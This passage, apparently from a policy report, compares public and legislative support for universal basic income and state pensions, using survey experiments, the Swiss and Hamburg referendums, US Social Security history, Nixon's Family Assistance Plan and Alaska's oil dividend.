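Right-wing respondents rated universal payments more than a point higher when they were funded by cuts to services such as health and education, while left-wing respondents rated them 0.77 points lower. Cutting targeted benefits had the opposite effect, possibly because left-wing respondents saw a UBI as a simpler substitute for various means-tested benefits. A plan that replaces existing programmes can therefore lose supporters on one side of politics as it gains them on the other. The right-wing group was small, so its scores are fairly uncertain, but the difference between 5.00 and 3.18 is too large to be explained by chance alone.

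It is unclear how replacing old-age pensions in particular would affect support for a basic income, because neither the Finnish nor the Spanish paper reports a separate result for pensions. The two papers used the same design, but the Finnish one lists pensions among the universal programmes to be cut, while the Spanish one lists them among the targeted programmes.

### Who pays, and what the money achieves

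Taxing the rich was the most popular feature in the Finnish experiment, with an average score of 4.96. In Spain, according to the LSE summary, raising income tax on the highest earners increased support for cash transfers more than any other feature did. In Germany, taxing the rich was by far the most popular way to fund a basic income, and a higher value-added tax, the kind of tax Andrew Yang proposed, was the least popular.

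Finns were at least as willing to support a universal payment when everyone's income tax rose as when only the rich paid more. But when a benefit went only to people in need, they strongly preferred to tax the rich. Such a benefit scored 4.39 on its own and 5.27 when combined with a tax on the highest incomes. Rincón and colleagues call this a "Robin Hood" effect. Social Security has neither arrangement, because it pays people who have worked and taxes wages only up to a ceiling.

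In Britain, a scheme's effect on poverty was the strongest influence on people's choices, and it mattered about as much to people who were financially comfortable as to those who were struggling. People disliked higher income tax, but raising every rate by three percentage points, which would take the basic rate from 20 to 23 percent, made no significant difference to a scheme's popularity. Nettle and colleagues estimate that even Conservative voters would accept rates of 40, 60 and 70 percent, compared with the existing 20, 40 and 45 percent, if poverty fell far enough.

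Combining several popular features can greatly increase support for a basic income. Busemeyer and Rinscheid predict 61 percent support in Germany for the most popular combination and 26 percent for the least popular. In 2016, 45 percent of Germans supported a UBI when asked a single general question. The most popular combination included a generous payment with no conditions, so it was still recognisably a basic income, although it excluded recent arrivals.

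### Whether age or past work explains the pensioner's advantage

Other experiments change the description of the recipient but not the programme. For a 2014 article, Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen asked Danes and Americans about a man on welfare. Some read that he had always had a regular job, had been injured at work and was eager to return. Others read that he had never had a regular job, was healthy and did not want to work. Danes were more supportive than Americans when given no information about the man, but the difference almost disappeared when people read either description. People in both countries wanted to help the injured worker and be stricter with the man who did not want to work.

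This suggests that Americans resist welfare partly because of who they imagine receives it. But the two descriptions differed in work history, blame and effort at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a record of past work.

In the Netherlands, Tim Reeskens and Tom van der Meer (2019) varied such traits separately in descriptions of unemployed people and asked respondents how generous each person's benefit should be. The answers depended most on whether claimants were trying to find work and whether they were to blame for losing their job, and next on whether they were of foreign origin. Immigrants who behaved well gained support, but respondents still granted them less than Dutch claimants who behaved in the same way.

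The two considerations that mattered most largely don't apply in old age, because few people expect a 75-year-old to look for work or blame them for not having a job. This could explain why pensions are popular even where they don't depend on contributions. But the Dutch experiment was about unemployed people, and the researchers did not test whether its results apply to pensioners.

A 2018 conjoint experiment in Germany, Italy and Britain, which Nettle and colleagues discuss in their review of earlier work, provides more direct evidence. Participants had to choose between spending on several social programmes at once. Pensions and education were the highest priorities, followed by family policies and then labour market policies. Pensions and unemployment benefits already existed in all three countries, so incumbency alone can't explain the difference. Contributions can't easily explain it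 either, because unemployed people have often paid in too. Old age, or the expectation of reaching it, is a more plausible explanation. Self-interest played some part, since pensioners gave pensions particular weight.

The British experiment on welfare schemes included separate payments for pensioners and working-age adults, but pensioners received at least as much in every scheme, so it didn't test whether participants thought pensioners should.

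A better test would describe people aged 55 and 75 with the same low income, half of each group with thirty years of contributions and half with none. If the 75-year-old without contributions got more support than the 55-year-old with them, age would matter more than contributions. The opposite result would make a UBI's lack of a contribution record a more serious weakness. The experiments described here leave out at least one of those comparisons. They suggest that age, and the freedom from blame that comes with it, explains much of the pensioner's advantage. Cato's finding that Americans are much less supportive of a flat pension suggests that contributions also matter.

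### Support for a UBI in the pandemic

The pandemic let researchers study whether people judge a UBI differently when millions lose their income through no fault of their own. *Why has the COVID-19 pandemic increased support for Universal Basic Income?* (2021), by Nettle and colleagues, reports a survey of 802 people in Britain and the United States in April 2020. Respondents supported a UBI much more strongly for the pandemic and its aftermath than for normal times. In a crisis, they cared more about having a system that was simple to run and reduced stress and anxiety.

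A month later the researchers asked another 400 people to compare a UBI with a system of targeted, conditional benefits. Again, they favored the UBI more for pandemic times than for normal times. But they judged both periods in the same survey, during the pandemic, so their answers show that they thought a crisis called for a different policy, not that support for a UBI had risen.

The increase doesn't seem to have lasted. Busemeyer and Rinscheid reviewed later research, including David Weisstanner's work on Britain, and concluded that the pandemic raised support only temporarily and didn't change which groups were for or against. However, Johnson, Nettle and Johnson (2026), in *Nice idea that people would vote for*, combined five British studies with 2,135 participants and found average support of 69 to 75 on a 100-point scale. The studies used several methods and focused particularly on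 young people and on areas where Labour had lost ground to the Conservatives, so their high scores can't show whether the national rise of 2020 persisted.

A wave of job losses from AI might have a similar effect if it were sudden and plainly not the workers' fault. Earlier research offers little evidence that gradual job losses have this effect. Busemeyer and Rinscheid note that studies have found no strong link between people's exposure to automation and their support for a UBI, but much of that work used data from 2016, when few office workers had reason to fear for their jobs.

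### What these experiments leave out

Participants in a conjoint experiment do not have to pay the tax, so a person who accepts a 40 percent tax rate on a screen might react differently to a smaller pay packet. In one comparison with real decisions, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto (2015) found that survey experiments closely matched the results of Swiss local votes on whether to grant immigrants citizenship. However, those voters were judging individual applicants, while a vote on a UBI would affect their own taxes and benefits.

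Respondents also have to take the proposal's promised effects as given. The British survey specified how much poverty would fall, and this affected people's choices more than anything else. In an election, opponents would dispute the figure. Nettle and colleagues point out that voters might want less poverty but doubt that the government could deliver it. The experiments' average effects also reflect combinations that no party would propose, such as a basic tax rate of 65 percent alongside a large rise in poverty.

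The experiments also leave out political organisations. Vanderborght reports that Belgian parties are deeply divided over a basic income and that trade unions oppose it, partly because of their own role in the welfare state. A design that is popular with individual respondents would still have to overcome the parties' divisions and the unions' opposition.

These experiments present every scheme on equal terms, which matters most for the comparison with Social Security. Respondents don't see the benefit they already receive beside the one that might replace it, and nobody reminds them of the years they have paid in. This helps researchers study a benefit's features, but it also removes the advantage an established pension would have in a real vote.

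## Referendums on pensions and basic income in Switzerland and Hamburg

In June 2016, 23.1 percent of Swiss voters supported a UBI. Three months later, 40.6 percent supported a 10 percent increase in state pensions. Both proposals failed, but the pension increase won 17.5 points more support, a smaller lead than pensions have in recent American polls. In 2024 the Swiss approved a similar pension increase, but in November 2026 they rejected a tax rise to help pay for it.

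### What each proposal would have paid

Taxes and contributions on earnings fund the Swiss state old-age pension scheme, known by its German initials as the AHV. Most pensioners also have other income, usually from an occupational pension. Any group that collects enough signatures can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment. Such a proposal is called a popular initiative, and it passes if a majority of voters and a majority of the 26 cantons approve it. All the Swiss proposals below were initiatives except the 2026 tax rise, which came from the government and Parliament.

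| Vote | Proposal | Who would receive money | Cost or revenue per year | Funding | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | UBI, with a suggested 2,500 francs a month per adult and 625 per child | Every resident | Cost of 208 billion francs | Left to Parliament | 23.1% |
| September 2016 | 10 percent increase in AHV old-age pensions | All present and future pensioners | Cost of about 5 billion francs at 2026 pension levels | No new tax specified | 40.6% |
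| March 2024 | A thirteenth monthly AHV pension payment each year | All present and future pensioners | Cost of about 4.3 billion francs in 2026, over 5 billion by 2035 | No new tax specified | 58% |
| March 2024 | Retirement age of 66 within a decade, then linked to life expectancy | Nobody | A saving for the AHV | None needed | 25% |
| November 2026 | Value-added tax (VAT) up from 8.1 to 8.5 percent | Nobody directly | Revenue of 1.4 billion francs | The tax itself | 44.8% |

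The cost of the September 2016 proposal is estimated from the cost of the thirteenth payment. An extra month's pension raises the annual total by one-twelfth, or 8.3 percent, so a 10 percent increase would cost about a fifth more.

The amounts for the UBI came from its sponsors, a group of artists, writers, intellectuals and business people. In the Bundesrat's *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Für ein bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen»* (2014), the Swiss cabinet applied them to the 2012 population:

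(6,577,492 adults × 2,500 + 1,461,568 children × 625) × 12 = 208 billion francs

That was 35 percent of national output. Following the sponsors' funding ideas, the cabinet assumed the UBI would replace 55 billion francs of existing benefits. A tax taking the first 2,500 francs of everyone's monthly earnings would raise another 128 billion. The last 25 billion would require a VAT increase of about eight percentage points.

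Under this plan, a worker earning 6,000 francs a month would have received 2,500 francs, paid 2,500 in new tax, and faced higher prices. Someone earning 1,500 francs would have ended up with 2,500. Anyone earning more than 2,500 francs would have had a guaranteed income if they lost their job, but no extra money while they kept it.

### The two votes of 2016

The 2016 votes are the best available comparison because they took place in the same country within four months of each other. Researchers also surveyed about 1,500 eligible voters after each. The table compares the results in gfs.bern's *Analyse VOX des votations fédérales du 05.06.2016* with those in Milic and Kübler's (2016) *VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 25. September 2016*.

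| Voters | For the UBI | For the pension increase | Pension's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23% | 41% | 18 |
| Under 40 | 26% | 33% | 7 |
| 40–49 | 28% | 37% | 9 |
| 50–59 | 28% | 37% | 9 |
| 60–69 | 25% | 54% | 29 |
| 70 and over | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| Green supporters | 56% | 62% | 6 |
| Social Democrat supporters | 39% | 71% | 32 |
| Christian Democrat supporters | 13% | 26% | 13 |
| Swiss People's Party supporters (right-wing) | 13% | 34% | 21 |
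| FDP supporters (pro-business liberals) | 9% | 18% | 9 |
| No party | 19% | 48% | 29 |

Some of these groups are small, so leads of less than about ten points are uncertain.

The pension increase's lead over the UBI came mostly from people over 60. Among voters under 30, 22 percent supported the UBI and 24 percent supported the pension increase.

Self-interest is only part of the explanation. People already drawing an AHV pension opposed the increase by 54 to 46 percent, although they would have received the money at once. Voters in their fifties should have strongly supported it according to Browning's sunk-cost argument, but only 37 percent did. Some older voters worried about the young. Milic and Kübler found that the oldest opponents were the most likely to say that the increase would share the burden unfairly, and a 64-year-old woman said she did not want to leave debts to her children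 and grandchildren.

Income made little difference to the UBI vote. Support was 24 percent in households with less than 5,000 francs a month and 21 percent in those with more than 9,000. American polls show a much larger difference between income groups, but the Swiss funding plan offered most low-paid full-time workers no immediate gain. Support for the pension increase was highest among people with somewhat below-average incomes, at 54 percent, and lowest in the top income quarter, at 34 percent.

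Party recommendations probably explain some of the pension increase's lead over the UBI. The Social Democrats opposed the UBI and supported the pension increase, and the lead was 32 points among their supporters. The Greens recommended a yes vote on both, and their supporters backed the two proposals almost equally. But the lead was also 29 points among voters who supported no party, so party recommendations do not explain all of it.

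The Swiss Trade Union Federation launched the pension initiative, while almost every party and interest group opposed the UBI. The lower house of Parliament voted 146 to 14 against the UBI. *Kein Ja, aber breite Diskussionen zur Vision eines Grundeinkommens* (Gsteiger 2019) reports that the UBI's sponsors knew it could not win and mainly wanted a public debate. Many voters seem to have understood it that way. The reason yes voters most often gave first was that the idea was good or deserved discussion, so the 23 percent yes vote may overstate how many wanted the policy.

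### Cost, work and sympathy for the aim

Of those who voted against the UBI, 59 percent complained about funding, as did 60 percent of those who voted against the pension increase. But 56 percent of the UBI's opponents also said that it would weaken the incentive to work. The pension increase drew no comparable objection. Its opponents' other main complaints were that well-off pensioners would also get the money and that the increase would burden the young.

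The pension's opponents were also much more sympathetic to its aim than the UBI's opponents were to the case for a UBI. Milic and Kübler found that 52 percent of the pension's opponents agreed that pensions had to rise because of higher rents and living costs. About a third of all voters believed that an increase was necessary but that the country could not afford it, and 71 percent of them voted no. Only a quarter of the UBI's opponents accepted the most popular argument for it, that it would give proper value to unpaid work in families and volunteering.

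The UBI's sponsors also presented it as an answer to jobs lost to technology. In a 2016 gfs.bern survey, 78 percent of yes voters and 18 percent of no voters considered this a sensible response. The survey did not establish whether the others doubted that the jobs would disappear or that a UBI was the right response. It took place well before AI systems could do much office work.

This pattern fits deservingness theory, but the UBI would also have needed 153 billion francs a year in new taxes, roughly thirty times the estimated cost of the pension increase. Voters who said the country could not afford it had a good case, and a cheaper version might have won more votes.

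There is some evidence against that. For *Entscheidmotive in den Abstimmungen vom 28. Februar und vom 5. Juni 2016* (2016), Bühlmann, Dermont and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment after the vote, in which participants chose between versions of a UBI. In the more representative of the two samples, about 1,000 people, the size of the payment made no difference to which versions were preferred by people who had voted no. The change that helped most was a ten-year residence rule for foreigners. However, because participants were only comparing versions of a UBI, the experiment doesn't show how many would have voted for a small one.

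### Hamburg's vote on a trial

On 12 October 2025, Hamburg voted on whether to run only a trial of basic income, which would not have committed the city to a permanent programme. The Statistikamt Nord's *Volksentscheide und Referenden in Hamburg seit 1998* records 37.3 percent in favour and 62.7 percent against. Turnout was 43.7 percent, so about 16 percent of eligible voters supported the trial. To pass, it needed both a majority of the votes and the support of one-fifth of eligible voters.

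The city's voters weren't simply rejecting everything that day. In the same election, 53.2 percent approved a citizens' initiative on climate policy.

Hamburg's 37 percent is well above the Swiss 23 percent, but Hamburg is a large city, and a UBI tends to do better in cities. A closer comparison is Basel-Stadt, a canton made up mainly of the city of Basel, where 36 percent voted for the full Swiss UBI in 2016. The two electorates differ in many ways, and the votes were nine years apart. Still, Hamburg voted only on a trial, and the proposal fell well short of a majority. Hamburg's result was also below the 45 percent of Germans who supported a UBI in a 2016 survey, which is a reason to be cautious about high support in European polls.

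Hamburg held no matching vote on pensions, so its referendum adds evidence only about the political weakness of a UBI. It is also unclear why people voted no. They may have disliked a basic income in principle, or thought that a trial was a poor use of the city's money.

### Why a pension increase passed in 2024

On 3 March 2024, about 58 percent of Swiss voters and a majority of cantons approved the thirteenth monthly pension payment. SWI swissinfo.ch's *Five key takeaways from Switzerland's pension votes* describes the measure as the first successful popular initiative to increase the AHV pension. Trade unions again led the campaign, and the benefit was only slightly smaller than the one voters rejected in 2016.

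Rising prices made the increase seem more urgent. gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse März 2024* (2024) reports that, in a survey of 3,277 eligible voters, a clear majority said inflation made higher pensions necessary. Health insurance premiums and rents were particular concerns. But the need for larger pensions can't be the whole explanation, because 69 percent of voters already accepted in 2016 that larger pensions were needed.

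The bigger change may have been in what voters thought the country could afford. The 2016 proposal failed because of doubts about funding. In 2024 many voters reasoned that if Switzerland could find money for Ukraine, foreign aid and rescuing banks, it could find money for pensioners. This argument made warnings about cost less persuasive, though it did not identify a source of funds. SWI swissinfo.ch reports that it was especially popular among conservatives, whose support the unions had lacked in 2016.

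The coalition was therefore broader. Supporters of the Social Democrats and the Greens were clearly in favour, as they had been in 2016, but so were most people who preferred other parties or none, except supporters of the FDP and the Green Liberals, a centrist environmental party. People in their sixties voted yes by a large majority, and people on lower incomes also helped the proposal pass. Younger voters tended to oppose it.

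Turnout rose from about 43 percent in September 2016 to 58 percent, with older people voting in especially large numbers. An extra monthly payment was also easy to understand. Opponents had a campaign budget of 3.56 million francs, compared with 1.54 million for the unions and their allies, so money doesn't explain the result. Some voters said that a letter from former cabinet ministers urging a no vote had persuaded them to vote yes. They felt that the ministers did not share the worries of people on small pensions.

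Inflation, turnout and the simplicity of the proposal all changed between the 2016 and 2024 votes, so the surveys cannot separate their effects. They do show that opposition to a pension increase could change. Many opponents in 2016 already liked the aim, so the 2024 campaign only had to convince them that there was enough money. A UBI campaign would also have to persuade people that everyone should receive the money, whether or not they work.

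### The same voters refused to work longer

On the day Swiss voters approved a thirteenth monthly payment of the state old-age pension (AHV), about 75 percent rejected an initiative by the youth wing of the FDP to raise the retirement age. A higher retirement age would have eased the AHV's finances without a new tax.

The FDP was the only party whose supporters backed it, with 51 percent in favor. The Swiss People's Party recommended a yes vote, but only 31 percent of its supporters followed that advice. Support among Social Democrats and Greens was 9 percent. Opponents told gfs.bern that working until 65 was long enough, that an automatic link to life expectancy was too inflexible, and that people over 60 already struggled to find jobs. People aged 55 to 64 made up 54 percent of the long-term unemployed in Switzerland, compared with an OECD average of 43 percent.

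That last objection would become stronger if AI made it harder for older workers to find new jobs. Raising the retirement age saves money on pensions, but people who can't find work then depend on other benefits for longer.

### The 2026 vote on paying for the extra pension

The government and Parliament eventually proposed raising the standard VAT rate from 8.1 to 8.5 percent. On 29 November 2026, 55.2 percent of voters and every canton except Basel-Stadt and Neuchâtel rejected the proposal, according to Moneycab's *AHV-Zusatzfinanzierung wird von Volk und Ständen verworfen* (2026).

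The tax would have raised about 1.4 billion francs a year, a third of the initial cost of the thirteenth payment. According to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise* (2026), pensioners are still entitled to the money despite the no vote, and the first extra payment is due in December 2026.

Some of the people who rejected the tax in 2026 had also opposed the extra pension in 2024. But 58 percent of voters approved the extra pension and 55 percent rejected the tax, so if the same people had voted both times, at least 13 percent of them would have approved the pension and then rejected the tax. The actual share depends on who voted each time.

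This is strong evidence that voters can approve a pension increase without approving a tax for it, but weaker evidence that they would rather lose the pension than pay. Parliament had separated the two decisions, so a voter could refuse the tax and still keep the benefit. A single vote on both the payment and the tax would better test how much voters value pensions. American surveys about a tax to prevent benefit cuts at least link the two.

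Swiss voters sometimes accept higher taxes for pensions, but they don't always want the rich to pay them. In September 2022, they approved a VAT increase of the same size for the AHV, in a reform that also raised women's retirement age to 65. In June 2015, 71 percent rejected a tax on inheritances worth millions that would have helped fund the AHV (Heidelberger, Arens and Vatter, *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 14. Juni 2015*).

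The reasons for the 2026 result are less certain than those for the earlier votes, because they come from commentators rather than a survey of voters. Political scientist Lukas Golder told Swiss television that the FDP had successfully used concerns about household purchasing power, and that young people did not know whether they would ever benefit from the AHV. The Swiss People's Party also opposed the tax and wanted to pay for the pension through savings elsewhere. Trade unions and most other parties supported the tax.

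A UBI would have faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale. The Swiss constitution caps the rates of VAT and federal income tax, and the 2016 initiative would not have raised those caps. The Bundesrat warned that voters could approve the UBI and then block the taxes it needed. The AHV can cope with a similar refusal for a while because it already has contributions, a reserve fund and a federal subsidy that covers 20.2 percent of its spending, but a new UBI would have had no such funding to fall back on.

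The AHV's reserve will now shrink faster, and Parliament has to find another source of money. Before the vote, Social Affairs Minister Elisabeth Baume-Schneider warned that a no vote would lead to discussion of pension cuts and a higher retirement age. Voters have already rejected a higher retirement age by three to one, so the remaining choices include higher contributions from wages, savings elsewhere in the federal budget, and smaller pensions.

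## How pension and cash programmes have been passed, enlarged and cut

Swiss voters enlarged their state pension in 2024 and rejected a tax to help pay for it in 2026. Similarly, for much of Social Security's history, the US Congress has raised pensions most readily when it could delay the cost. It has been much less willing to give cash to working-age adults, even in years when pensions were rising fast. But pensions do not always have the political advantage. Social Security was the weaker of two old-age programmes until 1950, and Congress cut it in 1977 and 1983. Alaska has paid unconditional cash to almost every resident since 1982.

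### A weak start, 1935 to 1950

When Congress debated the Social Security bill in 1935, a popular rival plan was far more generous and required no contributions. Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed a 2 percent tax on transactions to pay $200 a month to everyone aged 60 or over who gave up work and spent the money within 30 days. The average working American then earned about $100 a month (DeWitt 2010, *The Development of Social Security in America*). Townsend expected eight million people to take part. At that number, the plan would have cost $19.2 billion a year, or about a quarter of national output.

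President Roosevelt told his labour secretary that Congress "can't stand the pressure of the Townsend Plan" without a real old-age insurance system. In April 1935 the House rejected a cheaper version of the plan by 206 votes to 56, and the next day it passed the Social Security bill by 372 to 33. The Congressional Research Service notes that most of the 56 were conservative Republicans who opposed the whole bill, so the 56 votes overstate support for a generous pension.

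The House rejected the Townsend Plan again in June 1939, by 302 to 97. Nine days later it approved new Social Security benefits for wives, widows and children by 364 to 2. A New York Times editorial argued that the Townsend bill had made these additions look small. The Townsend Plan, a rival proposal that resembled a UBI for old people, may therefore have helped Social Security's first expansion pass.

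The new pension covered only about half of all workers and left out farm workers, domestic workers and the self-employed. The 1935 Act also gave states money for old-age assistance, a means-tested benefit that interested Congress more at the time. DeWitt reports that even by 1950, old-age assistance had more recipients than Social Security's retirement pension and paid them more on average.

Leading Republican senators wanted to consider merging the two programmes into one flat pension for every old person. The Senate agreed to study the idea, but Congress enlarged the contributory system instead. The 1950 amendments brought in about ten million more workers and raised benefits by an average of 77 percent. Robert Ball, who later ran the Social Security Administration, thought the amendments had "saved the concept of contributory social insurance".

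The 77 percent increase mostly made up for inflation. Benefits had not risen since 1940, while prices had gone up by about 71 percent, by DeWitt's figures. For someone who retired in 1940, the increased benefit was worth only about 4 percent more in real terms than the original one.

The means-tested programme stayed ahead of contributory pensions for a long time, which suggests that Americans did not always strongly prefer the contributory kind. But it stayed ahead partly because many people who were old in the 1940s had never worked in a job that Social Security covered.

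### Larger pensions without matching taxes

At first, a new contributory pension has many contributors and few recipients, so a government can pay the first retirees generously while keeping the tax low. Ida May Fuller received the first monthly US Social Security payment, of $22.54, in January 1940. She had paid at most $90 in payroll tax, because the tax had existed for only three years and took 1 percent of annual wages up to $3,000. Her first four payments covered that amount, and she lived to 100. A full-sized UBI would incur its full cost from the first year, because everyone would qualify immediately.

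The 1935 Act scheduled the combined tax on workers and employers to rise from 2 percent to 6 percent by 1949. Congress kept it at 2 percent until 1950, postponing increases seven times between 1942 and 1947, according to the Congressional Research Service. Members of both parties supported the postponements, arguing that the reserve was already large enough to pay benefits in the near future.

Cautious forecasts later made it easier to raise benefits. The programme's actuaries assumed that wages would not grow, but wages rose about 2 percent a year faster than prices until the early 1970s, so revenue kept exceeding the forecasts. Congress spent much of the surplus on higher benefits. Extending the system to new occupations also brought in contributions long before most of those workers retired. In December 1969 the House approved a 15 percent benefit increase by 398 votes to 0, and the increase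 required no rise in the tax rate or the ceiling on taxed earnings (Ball 1973, *Social Security Amendments of 1972*).

The largest Social Security increase of the period, 20 percent, came in 1972, an election year. President Nixon opposed it as inflationary, so its supporters attached it to a bill raising the limit on government debt, which he could hardly veto. The Senate adopted the increase by 82 votes to 4, and the House accepted it by 302 to 35. To help pay for it, the law raised the ceiling on taxed earnings from $9,000 to $12,000 over two years, which affected only higher earners.

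The increases of 1970, 1971 and 1972 together raised Social Security benefits by 52 percent, while prices rose by about 14 percent. The conditions that made this easy have largely gone. The programme already covers more than nine in ten workers, so it can add few new contributors, and its retirement fund is shrinking. The votes of 1950 to 1972 are therefore a poor guide to how readily Congress would enlarge pensions now.

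### Nixon's guaranteed income for families

In 1969 Nixon proposed replacing Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash welfare programme, with a guaranteed income for families with children. His Family Assistance Plan differed from a UBI because it was means-tested and required parents whom officials judged able to work to register for jobs or training. But it would have paid many working families that AFDC excluded.

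A family of four with no income would have received $1,600 a year, and the payment would have reached zero at an income of $3,920, according to Garvey of the Nixon Foundation. Families could keep the first $720 of earnings, then lost 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. A family earning $2,000 would have received:

$1,600 − 0.5 × ($2,000 − $720) = $960

The House passed the plan in 1970, and in 1971 it passed a second version by 288 votes to 132 as part of a larger bill, H.R. 1. The second version guaranteed a family of four $2,400, according to Time's *The Nixon and Mills Bill*. The Senate Finance Committee rejected the plan twice, and Michelmore writes that both conservatives and liberals reviled it. Many conservatives expected it to discourage work, while many liberals thought the payment was too low.

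Basic Income Today's *Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon's Family Assistance Plan* rightly argues that voters did not kill the plan, since Nixon proposed it twice and still won re-election easily. But the election did not test support for a guaranteed income, because Nixon's opponent, George McGovern, had proposed $1,000 a year for every American and dropped the idea during the campaign after heavy criticism.

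H.R. 1 also included help for poor people who were old, blind or disabled. The Senate approved Supplemental Security Income (SSI) for them by 75 votes to 0. Negotiators from the two houses then removed the family benefits, and the rest of the bill passed with a single vote against it in either house, according to the Social Security Administration's *1972 Amendments*. The law set SSI at $130 a month for a single person and $195 a month for a couple. An old couple could get $2,340 a year, almost as much as H.R. 1 had offered a family of four.

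Both were means-tested cash benefits that required no contributions and were to be funded from general taxes. Contributions and earmarked taxes therefore cannot explain why one passed and the other failed. The most obvious difference is that few people expected SSI's recipients to work.

Other differences also mattered. In *Talk on "The Other Welfare"*, Berkowitz (2013) points out that the state programmes for old and disabled people did not seem to be in crisis and that their rolls were falling. SSI mostly moved existing recipients into a federal programme, while the family plan would have added millions of new ones. Many white Americans also associated AFDC with Black mothers.

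The two decisions were also linked. Senator Russell Long, who chaired the Finance Committee, strongly opposed the family plan and promoted SSI. Berkowitz says that the plan's opponents needed an alternative and SSI provided one. Congress might have been less generous to the old and disabled had it not been refusing money to families at the same time.

SSI's later history suggests that its original image as help for the elderly had protected it. By June 1978, disabled people made up more than half of the caseload, and Berkowitz argues that this made the programme's political support less steady. In 1975, Congress created the earned income tax credit for poor parents, but only those with earnings. *The Institutional Origins of "Workfarist" Social Policy* (2007) treats SSI and this credit as ways Congress quietly redefined who should get income support.

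### Three recent expansions

In 2021, Congress briefly created something close to a guaranteed income for children. As part of its pandemic relief, it raised the child tax credit from $2,000 a year to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones, and made the full amount available to parents with no earnings. From July to December, the government paid half of the money in monthly instalments to the families of about 61 million children.

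The 2021 expansion of the US child tax credit expired at the end of that year. The House had voted to extend it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate was evenly divided and Democrats needed the vote of Joe Manchin, who objected to the bill's cost and wanted a work requirement for parents. Child poverty rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022 on the Census Bureau's broader measure, partly because other pandemic aid had also ended.

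Policy feedback theory suggests that so many recipients should have defended the credit more strongly. But they had received the monthly payments for only half a year, and Congress had to act to keep the payments going, whereas Social Security continues by default. The credit was also less popular when presented as a cash benefit. *Targeting, Universalism, and Other Factors Affecting Social Programs' Political Strength* (Greenstein, 2022) cites research in which support fell by 14 to 18 points when the question described the credit as cash for families.

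The Social Security Fairness Act, which President Biden signed in January 2025, repealed two rules that had reduced Social Security benefits for about three million people, mostly retired teachers, police officers and other public employees with separate government pensions. One of the rules had corrected a flaw in the benefit formula. The formula counts years in a job outside Social Security as zero earnings, so a well-paid teacher with only a few years of work covered by Social Security could be treated as a lifelong low earner and get a relatively generous pension.

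The repeal therefore helped people who had paid into Social Security for only part of their careers, yet they argued that they had earned the full benefit. Reciprocity in politics seems to depend more on whether people feel they have contributed than on how much they paid.

A majority of House members signed a petition to force a floor vote on the bill. The House then passed it by 327 votes to 75, and the Senate by 76 to 20. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at about $196 billion over ten years, but the Act included no new tax. Senators voted 62 to 34 against delaying the repeal until Congress had offset its cost to the trust funds, and 93 to 3 against raising the retirement age.

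In July 2025 Congress gave people aged 65 and over an extra tax deduction of $6,000 a year for 2025 to 2028. President Trump had promised to end taxes on Social Security benefits, but Senate rules barred changes to Social Security in the Republicans' budget bill. The deduction saves someone in the 12 percent tax bracket up to $720 a year. It does nothing for pensioners too poor to owe income tax, and it shrinks for single people with incomes above $75,000.

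| Measure | Who gained | Cost or funding | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child tax credit expansion, 2021 | Most families with children, including those without earnings | Over $100 billion a year, mostly through borrowing | Expired after one year |
| Social Security Fairness Act, 2025 | About three million people with separate government pensions, and some of their spouses | About $20 billion a year, with no new tax | Permanent |
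| Deduction for people 65 and over, 2025 | Older people who owe income tax, except those on high incomes | Lower tax revenue | Due to expire after 2028 |

The child tax credit cost about five times as much per year as the Fairness Act, which may partly explain why their outcomes differed. A fairer comparison will be possible in 2028, when Congress must decide whether to let a temporary benefit for older people lapse.

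### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays an equal annual dividend to almost everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state built from oil revenue. The first payment, in 1982, was $1,000, and recipients have never had to work or prove need.

Alaskans have defended the Permanent Fund dividend much as pensioners defend Social Security. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent opposed using some of the fund's investment earnings to balance the state budget. Unconditional cash can evidently become popular and hard to abolish once people receive it, which supports the explanation that pensions have a political advantage because people already receive them.

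Alaska's dividend has been easier to cut than to abolish. When oil revenue fell in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, reducing each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the money each year and that the governor may veto it. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising full payments, but legislators have usually approved less than the traditional formula would give. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, worth less than a third of the first one after inflation.

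Alaska also avoided the hardest part of creating a UBI, which is raising taxes to pay for it. The state had abolished its personal income tax in 1980, so residents got the dividend without a new tax on their pay. The dividend's survival shows that people will defend unconditional cash, but it doesn't show that they would vote for the taxes to fund it.

### New Zealand's pension without contributions

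New Zealand pays a flat, tax-funded pension to almost everyone aged 65 and over who has lived there long enough, whatever they have earned or saved. In 1974 a Labour government passed a law creating a compulsory contributory scheme, but the National Party campaigned against it, won the next election and replaced it with a generous tax-funded pension from age 60. In a 1997 referendum, 92 percent of voters rejected compulsory retirement savings accounts.

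Pensions can be popular without being funded by contributions, at least in a country where taxes have long paid for most benefits. But New Zealand has also cut its pension. It raised the pension age from 60 to 65 between 1992 and 2001, and from 1985 to 1998 a tax surcharge took back part of the pension from people with higher incomes.

### How governments cut pensions

Efforts to cut Social Security in the early 1980s show that how a cut is made affects whether it passes. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed an immediate 38 percent cut in benefits for people who retired early. Within days, the Senate in effect rejected the package, 96 to 0.

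Two years later Congress made a large cut with support from both parties. The trust funds were four months from running out, and a bipartisan commission had already agreed on most of the package. Congress added to it an increase in the full retirement age from 65 to 67, phased in from people who turned 62 in 2000 to those who turned 62 in 2022. According to DeWitt's figures, the increase saved nothing before 1990 but accounted for a third of the law's long-term savings.

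Lane (2025) calculates in *Protecting Social Security* that the later retirement age reduces the monthly pension by 12.5 percent for someone who claims at 62. The average-wage worker described earlier gets about $1,902 a month at 62, but would get about $2,175 under the same formula if the full retirement age were still 65. Few people who were 23 in 1983 would have noticed this loss of $272 a month in today's terms.

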